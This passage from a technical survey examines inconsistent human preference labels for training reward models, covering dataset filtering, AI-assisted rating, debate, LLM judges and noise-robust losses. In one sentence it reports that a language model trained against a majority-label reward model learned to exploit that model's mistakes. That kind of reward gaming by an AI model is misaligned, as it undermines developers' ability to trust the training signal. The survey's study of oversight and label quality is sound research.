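| Two lay raters (ICC) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and expert average (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Quadratic-weighted kappa and this form of ICC usually give similar values on the same data, so the choice of statistic probably doesn't explain the gap between the first two rows. The experts knew more about the subject, but each also rated many replies with the full guide, while each lay person saw only one post and three replies and used a simplified guide. Practice could account for part of the difference.

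Even the experts struggled to agree on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). The average lay score was about as close to the experts' average as the experts were to each other. Averaging removes some of the noise from both groups' scores, so this doesn't mean that three lay people are equal to one expert, but it does show that the lay people picked up on some of what the experts did.

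By majority vote, the lay raters also missed 12 of the 30 signs of endorsement that both experts had marked, finding only 60%. If their errors were independent, each rater alone would have found about 57%, so voting added very little.

These raters labelled behaviour rather than choosing between replies. Chi and colleagues also asked the lay raters how helpful the replies were. Replies written in the role of a friend averaged 2.87 out of 4 and those in the role of a therapist 2.78, although the friend's replies endorsed the user's account more often. More lay raters would make those averages more precise, but a developer still couldn't learn about the endorsement from the helpfulness ratings.

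### How HelpSteer2 reached a kappa of 0.79

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia raised agreement while collecting ratings from about 1,000 people. Three raters scored each response on five qualities. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth of them needed the extra two.

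Partway through, the team and its contractor, Scale AI, clarified the guidelines for unclear cases. They kept only the three ratings that agreed most for each sample, had people review every rating at least twice, and removed raters who consistently disagreed with the others. Finally, they dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. In total, they excluded about half of all ratings from the dataset.

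| Quality | Weighted kappa at first | Weighted kappa at the end | Gain from the improvements | Gain from the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | +0.241 | +0.085 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | +0.243 | +0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | +0.218 | +0.041 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | +0.123 | +0.011 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | +0.194 | +0.012 |

The last column shows the effect of the final filter, which selected data using only the helpfulness scores and did not make anyone a better rater. Agreement rose by about 0.08 for helpfulness and for correctness, which is almost perfectly correlated with helpfulness, and by about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity.

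The larger gain, from 0.465 to 0.706, combines the effects of clearer instructions, more careful reviewing, and keeping only the three closest ratings. Keeping the closest three can greatly raise measured agreement by itself. If five raters each tossed a coin, at least three would always match, so keeping three matching results would give perfect agreement. A second panel of five would still get the same majority result only half the time.

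Keeping only the closest scores can inflate agreement even on longer scales. If five people scored every response from 1 to 5 completely at random, keeping the three closest scores would produce a quadratic-weighted kappa of about 0.82, higher than HelpSteer2's final figure. HelpSteer2's ratings were clearly not random, since their initial kappa was 0.465, and most of its samples had only three raters to choose from. But a kappa of 0.8 calculated after this kind of selection is weak evidence that raters agreed.

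### Did HelpSteer3 use the same selection?

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues again kept the three labels that agreed most and dropped pairs where those three differed by more than two points. The published kappas are for the 40,476 pairs that remained.

| Subset | Extra requirement for raters | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | 0.896 |
| Science and maths | A relevant degree | 0.894 |
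| Code | Work experience in software | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering together, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Specialists may have raised agreement on harder material to the level seen on the general questions, or the filter may have brought every subset to about the same level.

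The lower multilingual figure may reflect that subset's smaller spread of labels rather than more disagreement between raters. A different contractor collected these labels, and its raters chose "slightly better" more often. Kappa compares disagreement with the overall spread of the labels, so a smaller spread lowers kappa even if raters disagree by the same amount. Calculating back from the published spreads gives about the same average squared disagreement between two raters in the multilingual and general subsets.

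The filter can also remove a strong dissenting rating. If four raters give a pair −3, 2, 2 and 3, the rule keeps the last three, and the dataset shows a clear preference for the second response with almost perfect agreement. The rater who thought the first response was much better might have been careless, been the only one to spot an error, or wanted something different. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can differ because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings.

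Filtering may still be worthwhile if it produces better models. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different datasets. The version trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 66.1% for the version trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, responses from stronger models and clearer guidelines. On older test sets made from ordinary human preferences, the HelpSteer2 version lost its advantage, scoring 66.5% against 67.7% for the HelpSteer version. Noise in the older labels could hide a real improvement, or the model may have learned the views of the raters whose labels were kept. Researchers could help separate these explanations by training one reward model on the raw labels and another on the filtered labels for the same pairs, then testing both on judgments from a new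 panel.

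## Can AI assistance make labels more reliable?

A language model can help a rater, for example by pointing out an error in a response, or it can replace the rater and choose the better response itself. This help makes raters more accurate when they can check the model's output, but it can also mislead several raters in the same way. Replacing raters makes labels cheaper and more consistent, but LLM judges match human labels best on items where people agree with each other, and they can repeat one mistake across thousands of pairs of responses.

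### Critiques that point out bugs

In their 2024 study of code critiques, McAleese and colleagues trained a critic model called CriticGPT, which quotes parts of an answer and comments on what is wrong with each. It trained mostly on code with planted bugs, in four steps:

1. A rater edited a program written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and described the bug.
2. The rater checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't strictly enforce this rule.
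3. The rater ranked three model-written critiques together with the description from step 1.
4. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT trained to score highly on it.

To compare people with the model, the team had experienced programmers review code either alone or with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. Other raters then compared the reviews without knowing who had written them.

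| Reviewer | Real problems found | Invented problems and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Substantially more | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those of unaided people 63% of the time, and preferred reviews by people using CriticGPT to those of unaided people 60% of the time. Adding a person removed some of the model's false claims but didn't make the reviews more popular than the model's own. Programmers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so the two together found about as many problems as the model alone.

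Better reviews don't necessarily lead to better preference labels. McAleese and colleagues tested labels directly in a smaller experiment. Raters saw two solutions to a hard programming problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked, without running the code. Showing them an early critic model's critique of each solution didn't help significantly. The team had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in them either.

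The team also didn't train a language model on labels from assisted raters, so the effect on the final model is unknown. They note that critics could remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that a consistent bias in the labels could make training worse.

### When raters trust the assistant too much

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain an error. An assistant flags 80% of the flawed answers and 15% of the sound ones, so 160 of its flags are correct and 120 are wrong. A rater who follows the assistant's flags exactly judges 840 answers correctly. A rater who works alone, catching half the errors and never marking a sound answer as flawed, judges 900 correctly. The first rater catches more errors but is less accurate overall.

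False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers contain an error, the same assistant raises 40 real alarms and about 140 false ones. Raters who check each alarm can still benefit, but more than three quarters of the alarms will be false, and raters may stop checking carefully.

Experts in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the errors planted in an AI system's ratings, which shows how hard it is to supervise an assistant. A team could test its own raters in a similar way by planting false critiques and counting how many they accept.

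### Two models arguing opposite sides

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, so each can strengthen its case by exposing the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read but the raters couldn't. Each question came with the correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

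Each model defended its assigned answer over three rounds, in up to 150 words per round. The models could quote the story, and software marked the quotes that matched the text. For comparison, some raters read arguments from only one model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge saw | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% correct | 48% |
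| One model arguing for one answer | 78% | 54% |
| Two models debating | 88% | 76% |

A rater who always believed the single model would be right half the time, and would always agree with another rater who did the same and was given the same argument. People were right much more often than that, but less often than with a debate. When the researchers made the arguments more persuasive, LLM judges became more accurate with a debate and less accurate with a single model.

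Raters were also more accurate when they were more confident. In debates where they couldn't question the debaters, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgments, and 94% of those were correct. Overall accuracy was 88%, so about 77% of the remaining judgments must have been correct. Letting raters question the debaters between rounds didn't improve accuracy.

The experiment suited debate well. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which every earlier reader with unlimited time had chosen the correct answer and called it unambiguous. Raters could also trust the marked quotes, without which the model defending the wrong answer could have made up a different story. Many preference pairs lack both advantages. If two raters disagree about whether a short answer is better than a detailed one, neither debater can quote a passage that settles the disagreement.

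### How Skywork divided the work

Helping raters and replacing them can be parts of the same project. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and used people and LLMs to select 26 million for training reward models. The first stage had five steps:

1. LLMs described each pair, including the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, and what a rater should look for.
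2. Raters corrected the descriptions and labelled a small share of the pairs. They could use search engines and LLMs, and had to use a search engine to check facts, but made the final decision themselves. The team called these labels "gold".
3. The team trained a reward model on labels from LLMs and tested it on the gold labels.
4. For every gold pair that the reward model got wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For a correct prediction made with probability *p*, it retrieved up to 8(1−*p*), rounded up, so a 60% prediction led to as many as four new pairs and a 90% prediction to one.
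5. Several LLMs labelled the retrieved pairs after seeing similar gold pairs as examples, and the system combined their answers.

The team repeated this process eight times and collected about a million pairs. In the second stage, they used the reward model to check tens of millions of existing labels without human help. They kept the labels that matched the reward model's prediction and used LLMs to decide the rest. They also trained a second reward model only on human-checked labels and used it as a further filter.

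Raters produced 2,000–3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000–120,000 in total. That is less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs, but the human labels guided the LLMs that judged many of the other pairs.

To find out what helped raters most, Liu and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of pairs in different ways. They then trained a reward model on each set and averaged each model's scores over several benchmarks.

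| What raters could use | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The LLM's description of the pair as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Search engines and LLMs as well | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before this test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be due to the choice of pairs. The last gain is too large to explain that way, and it is the best evidence here that assisting raters can improve a reward model. But most labels in such benchmarks come from automatic methods or other models, so raters who consult LLMs may also learn to match patterns in those labels.

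### What 81%, 87% and 93% measure

In another test, Liu and colleagues relabelled the gold pairs in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the old ones.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| People and LLMs | 87% | 77% |
| People and LLMs, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

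The first column covers pairs whose labels should be uncontroversial, such as those that depend on a fact. The second covers pairs on which people might reasonably differ. Both columns measure agreement with the gold labels rather than accuracy. Raters had used LLM tools to make those labels, so people without the tools were at a disadvantage.

LLM help raised people's agreement by six points on objective pairs but only one point on subjective pairs, likely because a search or a calculation can settle a fact but not a difference in taste. Adding examples raised agreement on subjective pairs by another seven points. The examples showed how the same team had decided similar cases, so the labels may have moved closer to that team's conventions without becoming a better record of what users want.

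The process also removed some disagreement before anyone could measure it, because raters prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and the team discarded any pair a rater couldn't decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these strict guidelines may miss minority preferences.

Over-reliance could affect the gold labels too. LLMs marked many responses as correct or incorrect before raters saw them, to save time. Raters spent from ten seconds to five minutes on a pair, and ten seconds is too short to check much beyond the LLM's verdict. If raters copied some of the LLMs' mistakes, people using the same tools later would repeat those mistakes and score higher in the table.

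### Choosing which pairs people should see

Routing means sending each pair to either a person or a model, depending on which is more likely to label it well for the cost. In the Skywork table, adding people to LLMs raised agreement with the gold labels by 12 points on objective pairs and 14 on subjective ones. Because these gains are so similar, sending subjective pairs to people and objective ones to LLMs would be little better than assigning pairs at random.

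More useful signs are that several LLMs disagree, that one LLM changes its choice when the responses swap places, or that a reward model contradicts an existing label. Skywork used the last sign, but sent the contradicted pairs to LLMs in its second stage. People could then label the pairs that still seem uncertain.

A judge's confidence can also help decide which questions to send to a second person. In the debate experiment, the 35% of judgments made with low confidence were right about 77% of the time. Suppose a second person read the whole story for each of those and was right 89% of the time, the accuracy Khan and colleagues cite for readers on hard questions. Overall accuracy would rise from 88% to about 92%, and only about a third of the questions would need a full reading.

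Sending only low-confidence labels to people doesn't catch confident mistakes. If a reward model and the original labels both favour long responses, they will agree, and no person will review the pair. When people checked a sample of labels that Skywork's second-stage filter had kept, they agreed with 86%. Some of the other 14% may be differences in taste, but the filter hadn't flagged any of them for further checking.

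A team can estimate how many such mistakes it is missing by having people check a random sample of the pairs the LLM labeled confidently. If the LLM labels 8,000 pairs confidently and people find 20 wrong labels in a random 200, the error rate for the whole group is probably between 6% and 15%. The people checking should not see the LLM's choice first.

### LLM judges and human disagreement

LLM judges tend to agree with people on the cases where people agree with each other. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) measured this in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, using UPHELD, a dataset of everyday conversations by professional writers. Models wrote alternative versions of each turn, and up to five people judged how closely each alternative matched the writer's version in content and style, and whether it was reasonable. Agreement among these raters was low,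 with an average kappa of 0.33.

The table shows how well LLM judges matched the most common human score.

| Agreement among five people | LLM judge on a five-point scale | LLM judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two gave the same score | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four did | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five did | 0.63 | 0.93 |

A low figure in the first row doesn't mean the judge was wrong, because only two people gave the most common score. But a team that tests its judge only on unanimous cases will overestimate how well it performs. Subasic and colleagues included some random replies and some simple rewordings of the original turn. People agreed most on these, and they are probably easy for an LLM too.

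Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable comparison in *HumanAgencyBench*, which tests whether chatbots support users' control over their own decisions, for example by asking clarifying questions. OpenAI's o3 model scored the responses against a rubric, and 468 online workers scored 900 of them, with about five people per response. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.583 between o3 and the average human score, but 0.320 between one person and the average of the others.

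The judge therefore matched the group better than a typical member did. But one person's score is very noisy, so a fairer comparison would use a second group. If the raters' errors were independent, the 0.320 implies that two groups of five would agree at about 0.6. On that estimate, o3 did about as well as five more online workers would have. Sturgeon and colleagues don't treat the workers' scores as the truth, and when they read cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they usually sided with o3.

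Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy directly on pairs of responses with a known correct answer. On JudgeBench, a set of such pairs, Liu and colleagues list an average accuracy of 59.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, scored 86.2% when it spent the most time reasoning. It chose the right response in every coding pair, where extra reasoning can find a bug, but in only 67.5% of pairs about factual knowledge, where reasoning can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know.

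### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

A hypothetical LLM judge that always picks the longer response would be right 60% of the time on a dataset where the longer response is better in 60% of pairs. By comparison, five people might each be right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes.

| | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate judgments agree | 100% | 58% |
| One judgment is right | 60% | 70% |
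| A majority of five is right | 60% | 84% |

Asking the judge five times doesn't help because it makes the same mistake each time. Real raters also share some biases, so their advantage would be smaller. But a developer who looked only at agreement would choose the worse source of labels.

Some biases are easy to detect. Khan and colleagues found that their LLM judges favoured arguments in certain positions, so they ran each debate twice, reversing the order the second time. They also limited word counts because the judges favoured longer arguments. Reversing the order would not reveal the length bias of the judge in the table, which would pick the longer response both times. Testing for length bias requires pairs in which the shorter response is known to be better.

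Using several LLMs helps only if they make different mistakes. In HumanAgencyBench, four LLM judges agreed with one another more (alphas between 0.718 and 0.797) than o3 agreed with the human average (0.583). The LLMs may all have detected problems that the online workers missed, or they may have learned the same biases from similar training data.

### Rewards from tests and rubrics

Some training doesn't need preference labels. When software can check a maths answer or run tests on a program, the result is used as the reward, so disagreement between raters doesn't affect it. Liu and colleagues describe growing interest in this method in 2025, particularly for training models to reason.

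The reward depends on the quality of the tests, since a program can pass all of them and still fail on an unusual input. Many requests also have no test. In Skywork's 40 million pairs, coding made up 33% of prompts and maths 7.5%. Another 40% asked for information, 11% asked for advice and 4% asked for creative writing. More than half of the prompts therefore fell outside coding and maths, the two subjects that software can mark most easily, though these shares describe public training data rather than what people ask chatbots.

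Rubric-based rewards cover more ground. An LLM judge marks a response against a rubric, and training can then use the total as the reward. HumanAgencyBench is an evaluation rather than a training method, but it scores responses in the same way. In one test, a student wants help understanding a statistics problem without being told the answer directly. Every response starts with 10 points and can lose points for these faults, among others:

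| Fault | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Gives the final answer | 7 |
| Gives a method that leaves the student nothing to work out | 5 |
| Asks no guiding questions | 4 |
| Doesn't help the student continue learning | 2 |

One chatbot's response had all four faults. The deductions add up to 18, so it scored 0, the lowest possible score. Another response had none of the faults and scored 10. The weights, like those in rubrics for human raters, reflect the priorities of the people who set them. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users would prefer lower-scoring responses, and advise developers not to train models to maximise these scores.

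Reward models trained on preferences were still competitive with rubric-based scoring in 2025. Liu and colleagues compare their 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that scores responses against written criteria, on RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench. The Skywork model scored higher overall (84.1 against 82.1) and was better at judging whether a response had followed precise instructions (66.2 against 54.4), but LMUnit did better on factual accuracy (87.2 against 84.6).

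Human judgment remains useful where several responses could be correct. In 2026, Subasic and colleagues still paid people to judge over 30,000 conversation turns for content, style and reasonableness. Human judgment can be useful even in maths, because an answer checker gives two correct proofs the same reward even if a student can follow only one of them.

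## How can training use labels that remain inconsistent?

Even with clear instructions, careful raters and AI assistance, some preference pairs will have conflicting labels. A team can discard those pairs, reduce their influence, correct for an estimated error rate, or train a reward model to predict disagreement. Each approach assumes something about why raters disagree, and can make the trained model worse if the assumption is wrong.

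### Discarding close pairs

Filtering out close pairs assumes that their labels are mostly noise. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta discarded pairs with similar responses. It could identify these pairs because its raters had marked how much better one response was, but many preference datasets record only the winner.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, used a reward model to estimate how close each pair was:

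1. They trained a reward model on all the pairs.
2. They calculated the absolute gap between the two scores in each pair.
3. They kept the pairs with the largest gaps and trained a second reward model on those alone.
4. They used the second reward model for RLHF.

GPT-4 compared the two responses in each of 512 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 12 times per pair, to test whether the gap measured how close the responses were. It agreed with the original labels 83% of the time for the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time for the 20% with the smallest.

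GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with responses that raters had preferred. The table gives the win rates and the share of pairs that the filter kept.

| Model and method | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, RLHF | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B, RLHF | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, RLHF | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
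| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Filtering raised the win rate by 5 to 11 points over using all the data. This somewhat overstates the gain, because Lin and colleagues chose the best results from several subset sizes, while the full dataset had only one size. Filtering also beat random subsets by 6 to 11 points, and those results were likewise the best from several sizes.

The filtered reward models were not noticeably better at predicting raters' choices, but they were more confident, with larger gaps between the rewards they assigned to responses. Larger gaps reduce the relative influence of the drift penalty on the language model, so some of the improvement may come from stronger optimization. Scaling up the original reward model's scores by a constant would test this without discarding any data.

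The mathematical argument for the filter is also weaker than the experiments. Training on one label instead of the true preference probability *p* adds a squared error of (1−*p*)²Δ² to a pair's loss, where Δ is the reward gap. Lin and colleagues conclude that pairs with high *p* are best by averaging the two factors separately, although the factors are related. If the reward model is accurate, the error is zero for a pair with no gap and largest for a gap of about 1.3, so the formula doesn't show that the closest pairs are the most harmful.

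### What the hardest pairs contribute

Filtering out too much data can also reduce performance. In the RLHF experiments, performance generally fell when the filter kept less than 50–60% of the data, although OpenLLaMA did best at 40%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned an oversimplified preference from the remaining pairs.

An earlier study of summaries supports this explanation. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 pairs, chosen by how often raters agreed. The model trained on a mixture of agreement levels predicted new labels best, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs did worst. The table shows how well the models' scores matched experts' rankings of summaries, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

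| Agreement in the training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Low-agreement pairs were poor training data on their own, but a model trained without them was worse at judging coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge than fluency, where a mistake is often obvious. Some of the differences are probably accidental, since the random and mixed sets had a similar spread of agreement, but the model trained on the random set scored 0.69 for factual consistency and the one trained on the mixed set scored 0.35.

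Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agree can increase the share of wrong labels. Suppose 40% of raters notice a hidden error and the rest prefer the flawed response. Three raters will all choose correctly 6.4% of the time and all choose wrongly 21.6% of the time. The filter then keeps 28% of such pairs, and 77% of their labels are wrong, compared with 60% of individual labels. If 80% of raters notice the error, the same filter keeps about half of the pairs, and only 1.5% of their labels are wrong.

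A reward model's score gap has a related weakness. If the model scores long responses too highly, it gives large gaps to pairs with one long and one short response, and the filter keeps them. Because Lin and colleagues use the absolute gap, the filter also keeps pairs in which the model gives a much higher score to the response the rater rejected.

### Using the strength of a preference

Instead of discarding close pairs, a team can make clear preferences count for more. Touvron and colleagues did this for Llama 2 by adding a margin *m* to the reward model's loss:

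$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

The larger of the two sets of margins tested set the margin *m* to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better/unsure". If the reward model already scores the preferred response 3 points above the other, the loss is only 0.05 without a margin but 0.69 with a margin of 3. Training with the margin therefore keeps widening the gap.

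The margin mainly improved accuracy on pairs with clearly different responses. The larger margins also made scores more extreme and were less accurate on pairs with similar responses. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the dataset grew.

This method assumes that a strong preference means a large difference in quality. It works poorly when raters strongly prefer different responses. If three raters call response A significantly better and one says the same of B, the loss with a margin of 3 is lowest when A's reward is about 3.7 higher than B's. The reward model would then predict that 98% of people prefer A, although a quarter of the raters strongly preferred B.

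### Training on vote shares

A soft label records the share of raters who preferred a response. If a share *q* chose A, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

where Δ is A's lead over B. For a three-to-one vote, *q* is 0.75 and the loss is lowest at Δ = log 3, or 1.10. These are the gaps that different labels would produce from the same four votes:

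| Training label | Gap with the lowest loss | Predicted share preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share of 0.75 | 1.10 | 75% |
| Four votes with a margin of 1 | 1.78 | 86% |
| Four votes with a margin of 3 | 3.70 | 98% |
| Majority label only | No limit | Approaches 100% |

The soft-label loss averages the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss over the four votes, so it is equivalent to training on each vote separately with equal weight per pair. Its advantage over a majority label is that training stops widening the gap between the two responses' scores once the predicted probability matches the vote split.

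Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared the two kinds of label using a 3-billion-parameter model. They tested accuracy on RewardBench and PPE-P, a test set of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

| Training data and label | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
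|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, vote shares | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Training on vote shares gave better probabilities for human preferences in both cases, but didn't always improve accuracy. Three of the four Brier scores were still worse than the score from always predicting 50%. When Fang and colleagues used the majority-label model for reinforcement learning, it also deteriorated quickly, because the language model being trained learned to exploit the majority-label model's mistakes.

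A vote share from only a few raters is a rough estimate, although the errors average out over many similar pairs. A two-to-two vote also produces the same soft label whether the raters were unsure or firmly divided.

### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

Noise-corrected losses treat some labels as accidental reversals of the right answer. Write *L*(chosen, rejected) for the ordinary DPO loss, and *e* for the assumed flip rate. The smoothed loss, which practitioners call conservative DPO or cDPO, gives some weight to the possibility that the label is backwards:

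$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-e)\,L(\text{chosen}, \text{rejected}) + e\,L(\text{rejected}, \text{chosen})$$

If a pair has one label and *e* is 20%, this loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The ordinary loss would keep widening the gap, which is dangerous if the label is wrong. But smoothing limits confidence in every label, so when flips have already shrunk the gap, it shrinks the gap further instead of restoring it.

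Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{chosen}, \text{rejected}) - e\,L(\text{rejected}, \text{chosen})}{1-2e}$$

To see why this works, suppose the correct label says that A beats B. The recorded label is correct with probability 1−*e* and reversed with probability *e*. Averaging the top of the fraction over those two cases gives

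$$\big[(1-e)^2 - e^2\big]L(A,B) + \big[-e(1-e) + e(1-e)\big]L(B,A) = (1-2e)\,L(A,B)$$

The terms with *L*(B, A) cancel, and dividing by 1−2*e* leaves the loss that the correct label would have given. With a true gap of 2 and 20% random flips, unlimited data would produce these gaps:

| Loss | Learned gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.99 |
| Smoothed | 0.56 |
| Unbiased | 2.00 |

The unbiased loss recovers the right gap on average, but its value for a single label can be far from its average. The table shows the weights it puts on the two losses and the standard deviation of its value for a single label when the gap is 2. The correct loss for a pair with that gap is only 0.13.

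| Flip rate *e* | Weight on the recorded label | Weight on its reverse | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 3.0 | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 10 |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 50 |

Removing the division by 1−2*e* would keep these numbers small without changing which model has the lowest loss. But it would shrink the useful signal by the same factor, so the noise would still be much larger than the signal. For a simplified class of models, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error is at most proportional to 1/(1−2*e*) divided by the square root of the number of labels. That fits the 25-fold increase in labels needed at 40% flips.

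The unbiased loss has another problem when each pair has only one label. The ordinary loss pushes less strongly to widen a pair's gap as the gap grows. The unbiased loss adds a constant push of *e*/(1−2*e*), which is 0.33 at 20% flips and 4.5 at 45%. If the model can memorize individual pairs, this push tends to keep widening their gaps, including on pairs with wrong labels.

### When one flip rate doesn't fit every pair

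Both corrections usually apply the same *e* to the whole dataset, although raters make more mistakes on some pairs than others. Suppose half the pairs have a true gap of 3 and a flip rate of 2%, and the other half have a true gap of 0.5 and a flip rate of 38%. The average flip rate is 20%.

With *e* set to 20%, the unbiased loss overcorrects the easy pairs. About 93% of their labels favour the better response, which is more than a 20% flip rate would allow, so the loss keeps widening their gaps without limit. It undercorrects the close pairs, where the learned gap is about 0.2 instead of 0.5.

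Raters' disagreement rate isn't a good estimate of *e* either, because raters also disagree when two responses are close in quality. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for that disagreement, and correcting for it again would exaggerate small differences in quality.

The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped. A small model predicts this probability from the responses' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and the language model's reward gap between them. Training begins with an ordinary warm-up period, then alternates between updating the flip estimates and updating the language model. The method uses ordinary DPO on a pair if its estimate is zero, ignores the pair at 50%, and trains on the reversed label above 50%.

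This method suits mistakes that become more common when responses are long or similar, but not every bias. Its features record how much the two responses differ in length but not which one the rater chose, so it can't directly learn that raters wrongly favour long responses more often than short ones. Like the Dawid–Skene method, it also can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference, so it may treat a minority label as flipped and train on the opposite label.

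Comparisons between these corrections are hard to interpret because each team tends to find that its own method works best. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found that their unbiased loss beat both ordinary and smoothed DPO on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's data. In *CompassDPO*, the unbiased and smoothed losses made performance fall more slowly as more labels were flipped, but it still dropped noticeably at higher rates. Those flips were uniformly random, as the corrections assume. The corrections would probably work less well on real labels, where errors are concentrated in certain pairs.

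### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts how much scores for a response vary, as well as how high they are. In the simplest version, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation *s*, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to that point.

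Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on how strongly raters preferred a response. They treated a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and above 1.5 as a significant one. The predicted spread then changes which labels the model expects, even if two responses have the same mean:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference either way | Significant preference either way |
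|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | Under 1% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

Soft labels would be the same in both rows, but the model can represent the first row as two similar responses and the second as a divided group. Training fitted these predictions to the raters' actual labels, adjusting for the tendency to judge similar responses alike.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict what share of raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It classed a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 were likely. To measure detection of strongly divided pairs, they used AUROC, the chance that a divided pair receives a higher disagreement score than a pair on which raters agree. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

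| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Single score, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
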